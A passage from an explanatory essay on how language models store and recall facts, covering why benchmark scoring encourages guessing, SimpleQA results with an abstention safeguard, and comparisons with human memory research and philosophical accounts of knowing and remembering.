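Training a model further on facts that its weights don't already hold can make it more likely to invent answers. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Gekhman and others in which fine-tuning on new information at first reduced the rate of invented answers, then raised it. The model learned new facts more slowly than those it could already recall, and its errors on other questions increased as it learned the new facts. Stopping the training early therefore avoided much of the harm.

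One possible explanation is that each new fact trains the model to give a specific answer when it has nothing to recall, and the model then does the same with other questions. Another is that learning new facts damages old ones, as Zucchet and colleagues found when they fine-tuned a small model on facts about new people. The model would guess more often in the first case and have fewer facts to recall in the second. Either would increase errors, so an increase alone isn't enough to distinguish between them.

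### Tests that reward guessing

Developers train models to decline some questions, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5 per cent chance of being right therefore earns 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and one gave partial credit.

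OpenAI's web page on the same research, *Why language models hallucinate*, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, the set of questions about obscure facts. The older o4-mini got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong, and declined to answer 1 per cent. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong, and declined 52 per cent. On accuracy alone, o4-mini would rank higher, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

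The April 2026 paper tested four leading models from 2025 on the same questions. It gives each model's accuracy and a net score that subtracts wrong answers, and the other percentages can be calculated from these to within about a point. The researchers also tried a simple safeguard in which the model answered twice, compared its answers and declined to answer if they disagreed.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard | Declined, with safeguard |
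|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

Claude Opus 4.5 gave far fewer wrong answers than GPT-5, mainly because it declined to answer more often. When it did answer, it was wrong about 45 per cent of the time, compared with about 47 per cent for GPT-5. SimpleQA's questions are difficult, so we should expect much lower error rates on everyday ones. The researchers caution against treating the results as a controlled comparison, because they ran the models with default settings and didn't adjust for cost.

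The safeguard's results show that many wrong answers are unstable guesses. In Gemini 3 Pro, it removed about two thirds of the wrong answers and about a seventh of the right ones. The remaining wrong answers may include stored falsehoods and guesses the model makes consistently.

Kalai and colleagues recommend that tests state the scoring rule in the question. If a wrong answer costs L points and declining costs nothing, a model with probability p of being right should answer only when

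p > L / (1 + L)

A one-point penalty sets the threshold at 50 per cent, and a three-point penalty sets it at 75. When the question included the rule for a one-point penalty, Grok 4's net score rose from 0.02 to 0.22. But with penalties of three or nine points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by declining every question.

These results show that accuracy scores favour guessing, but not how much they have influenced the models that companies release. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer over half the questions even though most popular tests gave no credit for doing so, so developers can choose to accept a lower score. A more direct test would be to train copies of one model with different penalties for wrong answers and compare how often they guess. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely say how confident a model should be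 before it answers, so a model that follows such instructions well might still guess too often in ordinary conversation.

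## Human memory research: how a person recalls the same fact

Some people can answer "Kingston" without remembering learning it. Others may think of a geography lesson or a holiday. Psychologists attribute these experiences to different kinds of memory, and only the first clearly resembles how a language model recalls a fact.

### Facts and events

In 1972, the psychologist Endel Tulving distinguished semantic memory, which is organised knowledge of words, concepts and rules, from episodic memory, which is memory for personal events and for when and where they happened. A person uses semantic memory to recall Jamaica's capital and episodic memory to remember the geography lesson where they learned it. In *Episodic Memory* (2002), Tulving described episodic memory as the system that makes "mental time travel" possible.

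Brain damage can affect memory for events far more than memory for facts, or the reverse. *Memory as Social Glue* describes K.C., who had a motorcycle accident in 1981 and lost nearly all of his hippocampus, a structure deep inside each side of the brain. He could no longer re-experience events from any part of his life, but he kept most of what he had learned about the world before the accident. Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, describe the opposite pattern in semantic dementia. People with this disease lose much of their general knowledge but can still recognise things they have experienced recently.

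A language model's weights hold facts about the world but no memories of personal experiences. The text in its prompt is the closest thing it has to a record of recent events. Gema and colleagues stopped a model from using that text while leaving most of its recall of facts intact, which is loosely similar to K.C.'s case.

### People who learn facts but forget events

People, like language models, can recall a fact without remembering the occasion when they learned it. The clearest example is developmental amnesia, which results from damage to the hippocampus in childhood, often because of a lack of oxygen at birth. According to *Using recognition testing to support semantic learning in developmental amnesia*, children with the condition forget birthday parties and conversations and often lose their belongings, although their early language development is normal.

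In 1997, Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three such patients in *Differential effects of early hippocampal pathology on episodic and semantic memory*. Their brain injuries occurred at birth, by age four and at age nine. All three went to mainstream schools and had low-average to average factual knowledge, despite severe amnesia for everyday events. Tulving and Markowitsch (1998) supported the conclusion that people need the hippocampus to remember events but not necessarily to learn facts.

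In *Semantic memory in developmental amnesia*, Elward and Vargha-Khadem (2018) review a later study of 18 patients. On scales where the average is 100, the patients had a mean IQ of 95 and a mean memory score of 61, while a matched group scored 108 for memory. The patients also did very well on tests of vocabulary and word meaning.

In one experiment, researchers taught new facts to a patient named Jon and a group of other people. The others could reliably recall the facts after three rounds of learning, but Jon recalled only half of them after six. Twelve weeks after the first session, Jon recalled 17 per cent of the facts from that session and 33 per cent of those from the second, compared with 20 and 41 per cent for the others. The scores were closer by then because the others had forgotten more. They may at first have relied on memories of the sessions themselves. With only one patient,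 the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in the final scores.

Patients can also recognise facts before they can produce them. Three patients, including Jon, studied written texts six times and answered questions after each reading. They learned about 35 per cent of the information and made no progress after the third reading. In another experiment, four patients watched videos based on the same texts and practised with multiple-choice questions. They later answered 85 per cent of the questions correctly without seeing the options. The videos may have contributed to the higher score, and the test reused the practice questions. The language models trained by Davidson and colleagues also recognised new facts before they could produce them.

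Researchers still disagree about whether people can learn facts without the hippocampus. *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus* points out that the three patients described in 1997 still had 43 to 61 per cent of the normal hippocampal volume, but also cites a suggestion that a reduction of about 40 per cent probably means nearly all the nerve cells have been lost.

Age at injury may matter too. Elward and Vargha-Khadem describe a woman who suffered hippocampal damage at 40. She kept her old knowledge but had trouble learning new words and the names of newly famous people. Vargha-Khadem, Gadian and Mishkin studied 11 patients injured at birth or in childhood, and found the same contrast between facts and events whatever the age at injury. A younger brain may therefore be able to learn facts in another way, but few adults have damage limited to the hippocampus, so the comparison is difficult.

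Jon, who has developmental amnesia, can know Jamaica's capital without remembering how he learned it. So a model's lack of such a memory doesn't by itself distinguish it from all people or show that it doesn't know the fact.

### Fast and slow learning

In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the brain has two complementary learning systems. In their theory, the hippocampus quickly stores individual events, while the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, gradually learns what many events have in common. They based the theory partly on a failure of artificial neural networks, which can lose old associations if they learn new ones too quickly.

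A model's weights resemble the slow system because the model usually learns a fact gradually, over many readings. Fast learning can also damage the weights, as fine-tuning did in the experiments by Zucchet and colleagues.

The prompt serves part of the hippocampus's function, since a model can use a new fact after reading it there once. In the theory of human memory, the brain gradually transfers knowledge gained from events to the neocortex. But if a user tells a model that Jamaica has moved its capital, the model's weights don't change unless someone trains it on that text.

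Even with a severely damaged hippocampus, Jon learned half of a set of facts in six rounds. In the OLMo experiment, the model read passages ten times during ordinary training, but its gains from them soon began to fade. The tests differed too much for an exact comparison, but they don't suggest that people without normal episodic memory must learn as slowly as a model does in training.

### Keys in the hippocampus, values in the neocortex

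Gershman and colleagues propose that the brain also uses key-value memory, with keys in the hippocampus and values in the neocortex. They compare the keys to a book's index, which helps a reader find a subject but doesn't explain it. They start from Kohonen's associative memory.

Separate keys and values can serve different purposes, the keys to be easy to tell apart and the values to preserve the content of a memory. In a small simulation, Gershman and colleagues trained both kinds of vector to return the right content for each key. The keys for different classes moved far apart, and the values moved towards the content they had to represent.

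When people learned overlapping routes, the patterns of hippocampal activity for the shared stretches gradually became less alike. People whose patterns diverged more were better at telling the routes apart. Similarly, moving the keys for Jamaica and Cuba apart in a language model would reduce the interference between Kingston and Havana.

In another experiment, rats learned to expect a shock in one place. A day later, they froze with fear only in that place, but after a week they also froze in a different one. Briefly returning them to the original place made them distinguish the two places again. This reminder didn't work in rats with hippocampal damage, as we would expect if the hippocampus stored the keys used to retrieve particular memories.

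This proposal is more convincing for memories of particular events than for facts such as Jamaica's capital. K.C. kept most of his old factual knowledge after losing nearly all of his hippocampus, so the hippocampus can't have held the only keys to those facts. Gershman and colleagues also acknowledge that how the brain could implement key-value memory is an open question.

### Forgotten or out of reach

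Gershman and colleagues argue that people usually forget because they can't reach a memory, rather than because the brain has erased it. In one experiment they cite, people learned to associate words with locations. Over time, they recalled fewer locations, but they recalled those as accurately as before. If the memories had gradually faded, we would expect the remaining answers to become less precise.

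In another experiment, people learned a series of word lists and had to recall the one before the most recent. Their success depended on the length of the list they were recalling, but not on the length of the newer one. This suggests that the new words weren't pushing the old ones out of memory. Similarly, Calderon and Yona found that language models encode many facts that they fail to recall.

A memory that returns after a hint must have been stored, but one that never returns could be either lost or still stored but inaccessible, so these results don't show that the brain keeps everything. Estimates of the brain's capacity are little help because they range from 10⁷ to 10¹⁵ bits. At 2 bits per weight, gpt-oss-120b would hold about 2.3 × 10¹¹ bits, well within that range.

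Gershman and colleagues also cite a proof that a linear layer trained by gradient descent can be written as

W = W₀ + Σ xₙᵀ eₙ

Here W₀ is the matrix before training, xₙ is the layer's input at step n, and eₙ is the error signal at that step, scaled by the size of the update. Every training input contributes a term to the sum, so Gershman and colleagues say that such a layer never forgets.

That conclusion applies to the full list of terms, but the trained matrix contains only their sum. If one step adds 0.2 to a weight and a later step subtracts 0.2, the weight is the same as if neither step had happened. When later training cancels a whole term in this way, the model loses that fact completely, and no question can retrieve it.

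### Knowing that you know

People can sometimes tell that they have stored an answer before they can produce it. In 1966, Roger Brown and David McNeill read out definitions of uncommon words to create tip-of-the-tongue states. People in this state often knew the word's first letter or its number of syllables. Language models have a rough counterpart in facts they can recall only by thinking.

Joseph Hart began measuring the related "feeling of knowing" in 1965. In a typical experiment, people try to answer general-knowledge questions and then judge whether they would recognise the answers they couldn't recall. A later recognition test shows whether they were right. Gershman and colleagues report that these judgements predict recognition, though not perfectly. People can also say whether they know the answer to a trivia question faster than they can give it.

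In the key-value account, a question can match a key even when the person can't retrieve the value, so someone would sense that they know Jamaica's capital before "Kingston" comes to mind. Brown and McNeill's experiment suggests another explanation. People could sometimes recall a word's first letter without recalling the whole word, so they might judge that they know a word from fragments of it. Both processes could contribute.

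The feeling of knowing can also mislead, because making the words in a question more familiar can strengthen it without helping people recall the answer. The known-name features in language models have a similar weakness.

### Sources and false memories

People often remember a fact but forget or confuse its source. Marcia Johnson and colleagues argued in 1993 that memories usually have no label for their source. People infer the source from details such as sounds, places and feelings, so they can mistake something they imagined for something they saw.

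A model can't use memories of this kind to work out where it learned that Kingston is Jamaica's capital, so if it names a source without searching, it is recalling or guessing that source.

Jon's behaviour shows how general knowledge can replace a missing memory. He usually took the lift from the underground station to the street on his way to a laboratory in London. One day the lift was out of order, and he had to climb 171 steps. When he arrived at the laboratory, he confidently reported that he had taken the lift. When asked how he knew, he said, "I always take the lift!"

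Jon's answer was sincere, like the false memories that doctors call confabulation, though Elward and Vargha-Khadem don't use that term for it. He gave the most likely answer, much as a model does when it guesses. But Jon had experienced the event he was asked about, whereas the model had only text to learn from.

Patients with developmental amnesia don't always fill gaps in this way. In the video experiment, they became upset when they couldn't recall what the videos showed. They could therefore notice some failures of memory, even though Jon didn't notice his mistake about the lift.

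### Memory tests given to language models

Healthy people also remember things that didn't happen. In a test developed by James Deese, Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott, people study lists of related words, such as "thread", "pin", "eye" and "sewing". They often recall or recognise "needle", although it wasn't on the list. Psychologists call such a missing word a lure.

*Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (Cao, Schooler and Zafarani, 2025) tested GPT-4.1 on eight of these lists, 120 words in total. The model recognised every word it had studied. It also wrongly accepted 11.4 per cent of the lures, compared with 5.3 per cent of other words that weren't on the lists. Each list has one lure, so the model accepted slightly less than one of the eight per run on average. Two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, rejected every lure. Together, these results are weak evidence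 of a human-like effect.

The test also differs from the human version in that the word list stays in the model's prompt, where attention heads can access it, whereas a person no longer has the list. The experiment therefore tests retrieval from the prompt. The weights may still cause the mistakes, since they link "needle" to "thread".

Cao and colleagues also tested the fan effect, a form of interference that John Anderson described in 1974. People have more trouble with a fact when they have learned many other facts about the same person or place. The number of facts connected with an item is its "fan", so if someone learns that a lawyer has been to a park, a church and a bank, the lawyer has a fan of three.

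The researchers gave GPT-4.1 pairs of invented objects and locations, with fans from 1 to 20. The model then had to say whether each test pair was old or new. The new pairs combined objects and locations that had appeared separately in the studied facts. For each pair, the researchers calculated

evidence = ln (P(old) / P(new))

A positive value means the model favoured the answer "old". At a fan of 1, the model recognised 97.0 per cent of studied pairs and wrongly accepted 16.9 per cent of new ones. At a fan of 20, it recognised 98.8 per cent and wrongly accepted 52.5 per cent.

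This result helps to distinguish two theories of human memory. In ACT-R, a computer model of human thought, the link from an item to each of its facts has the strength

S − ln(fan)

where S is the maximum strength. Raising the fan from 1 to 20 weakens each link by ln 20, or about 3. Studied facts should therefore become harder to recognise. But GPT-4.1's average evidence for studied pairs rose from about 6.6 to 8.3, while its evidence for new pairs rose from −4.7 to 0. This fits a global-matching theory better, in which a pair seems familiar because each of its parts has appeared many times.

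Human results are mixed on whether a higher fan reduces correct recognition. In one earlier study, people wrongly accepted 9 per cent of new pairs at a fan of 1 and 22 per cent at a fan of 4, but their recognition of studied pairs did not fall consistently. In another, raising the fan from 1 to 2 increased false recognition from 3 to 7 per cent and reduced correct recognition from 98 to 90 per cent. The model's results are closer to those of the first study.

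The highest fan level also has a design problem. The paper describes 20 objects and 20 locations at each level, which can form only 400 pairs. At a fan of 20, all of these would be studied facts, so it is unclear how the researchers made new pairs from the same items. False recognition had already begun to rise at a fan of 3, so the trend doesn't depend on the highest level alone.

As with the word lists, all the studied facts were in the prompt. The results show how a model handles competing statements in a long text, but not whether it confuses countries when it has many facts about them stored in its weights.

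### Searching for animals

*Comparing Semantic Navigation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Paris-Colombo, Cabral-Carvalho and Toro-Hernández, 2026) compared lists of animals from 82 people with lists from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. This test depends more directly on the weights, because the prompt contained no list of animals to copy and the models had to get the names from their weights. They could still use the animals they had already listed to choose the next one.

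The people had three minutes to name as many animals as they could. The models had no time limit, but the researchers matched the lengths of the models' lists to the human lists. Each model produced lists at eight settings of temperature, which controls how random its word choices are. To make the lists more varied, the researchers also had the models answer as people from 30 occupations.

They then used a separate model to turn each growing list into a vector. If xₜ is the vector for the first t animals, the size of the next step is

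step = 1 − cos(xₜ, xₜ₊₁)

The cosine is close to 1 when two vectors point in nearly the same direction. The step from "dog" to "shark" should usually be larger than the step from "cat" to "dog". The researchers also measured how widely each list spread around its average and how predictable its pattern of long and short steps was.

On average, people took larger steps, covered a wider range of animals and followed less predictable patterns than all three models. Paris-Colombo and colleagues suggest that people alternate between searching a familiar group, such as pets, and jumping to a distant one. The models tended to stay closer to what they had already listed.

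Changing the temperature could make a model resemble people on one measure, but the matches followed no clear trend. GPT-4o's steps were statistically indistinguishable from human ones at temperatures of 0, 0.45, 0.6 and 1, but not at 0.15, 0.3, 0.75 or 0.9, so some of these matches may be due to chance.

Paris-Colombo and colleagues conclude that no setting matched people on all three measures. Gemini at a temperature of 0.6 seems to come close. It matched people on step size and range, and the paper's description suggests it may also have matched them on predictability.

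The models' roles also complicate the comparison with people. A model playing a fisherman might mainly list fish, while the people in the study answered as themselves, so the models' narrower range could come partly from the instructions. The predictability measure is hard to interpret too, because a step counts as "long" if it is above the median for that list, so about half the steps in every list are long.

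Naming animals also differs from naming a capital because a person or model can list many animals in any order, whereas "The capital of Jamaica is" has only one right answer. The experiment provides evidence about how people and models move between related words, but little about how they recall a particular fact.

### Does the model know, believe or remember the capital?

Whether a model "knows" that Kingston is the capital of Jamaica depends partly on what we count as knowledge. Calderon and Yona require correct answers across different wordings and in both directions, from country to capital and from capital to country, because they think superficial changes to a question shouldn't affect whether a model can answer it.

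This standard may be too strict. A person with "Kingston" on the tip of their tongue would fail it, but most of us would say they know the capital and can't think of it. It may also be too easy in other cases. A model could consistently name the right place of death by guessing from the person's first name. Reverse questions would catch some of these guesses, but consistent answers alone don't show that the model has learned the fact.

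Belief doesn't require the fact to be true, so a model trained only on books from the 1850s could believe that Jamaica's capital is Spanish Town. Beckmann suggests that philosophers' distinction between occurrent and dispositional beliefs could apply to language models. An occurrent belief is active at a particular moment, while a dispositional belief persists when the person is thinking about something else. You probably believed that Paris is in France before you read this sentence, even if you weren't thinking about it.

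Beckmann proposes that occurrent beliefs correspond to features in a model's internal states, which probes might detect, and dispositional beliefs to associations in its weights. The link from Jamaica to Kingston would then be a dispositional belief, which could become occurrent when the model processes a question about Jamaica. He leaves a fuller defence for future work.

However, an association isn't always a belief. Many readers link Sherlock Holmes with Baker Street without believing that he lived there. A model's weights may contain the same link because the names often appear together. The link would count as a belief only if it also affected what the model treats as true. The models trained by Davidson and colleagues accepted both an old and a new answer, so it's unclear from their weights which one they believed.

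Asking whether a model remembers a fact also means asking where its answer came from. In ordinary language, we can remember a fact without remembering an event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of remembering that Descartes died in Sweden. In this sense, it seems reasonable to say that a model remembers that Kingston is Jamaica's capital, if we accept that it knows the fact.

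In 1966, Charles Martin and Max Deutscher developed a stricter account of remembering events. Michaelian and Robins (2018) explain in *Beyond the causal theory* that it requires a person to have experienced the event and to represent it now. The experience must also have caused the present representation through a memory trace, something the experience left behind. On this account, Jon doesn't remember climbing the stairs, because his answer comes from what he usually does.

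Hoerl discusses the difference between a person who remembers an event and one who can describe it only because of a diary entry. Even if they give the same description, something other than the diary must support the first person's answer. Similarly, a language model that recalls a fact must rely on something other than the prompt, whereas one that uses retrieval can take the fact from the prompt.

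Training on text about Jamaica leaves a causal trace in the model's weights, so recalling the capital meets part of the theory's requirements. But it's doubtful that a model experiences a training passage as an event, and when it names Kingston, it isn't representing that passage. Deutscher (2017), in *Memory*, also describes the view that a trace must preserve some of the structure of what we remember. The link between Jamaica and Kingston might preserve the relation between the country and its capital, but that is different from preserving the occasion when the model read about it.

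Michaelian and Robins describe how problems with the causal theory led some philosophers to develop postcausal theories. If remembering doesn't require a causal link to the original experience, we can't determine whether a model remembers from the changes that training made to its weights. We would need another way to separate remembering from imagining, such as how reliably the process produces accurate accounts of the past. Even a model that nearly always names the right capital wouldn't be remembering an event, because the name of a capital isn't an account of anything that happened to the model.
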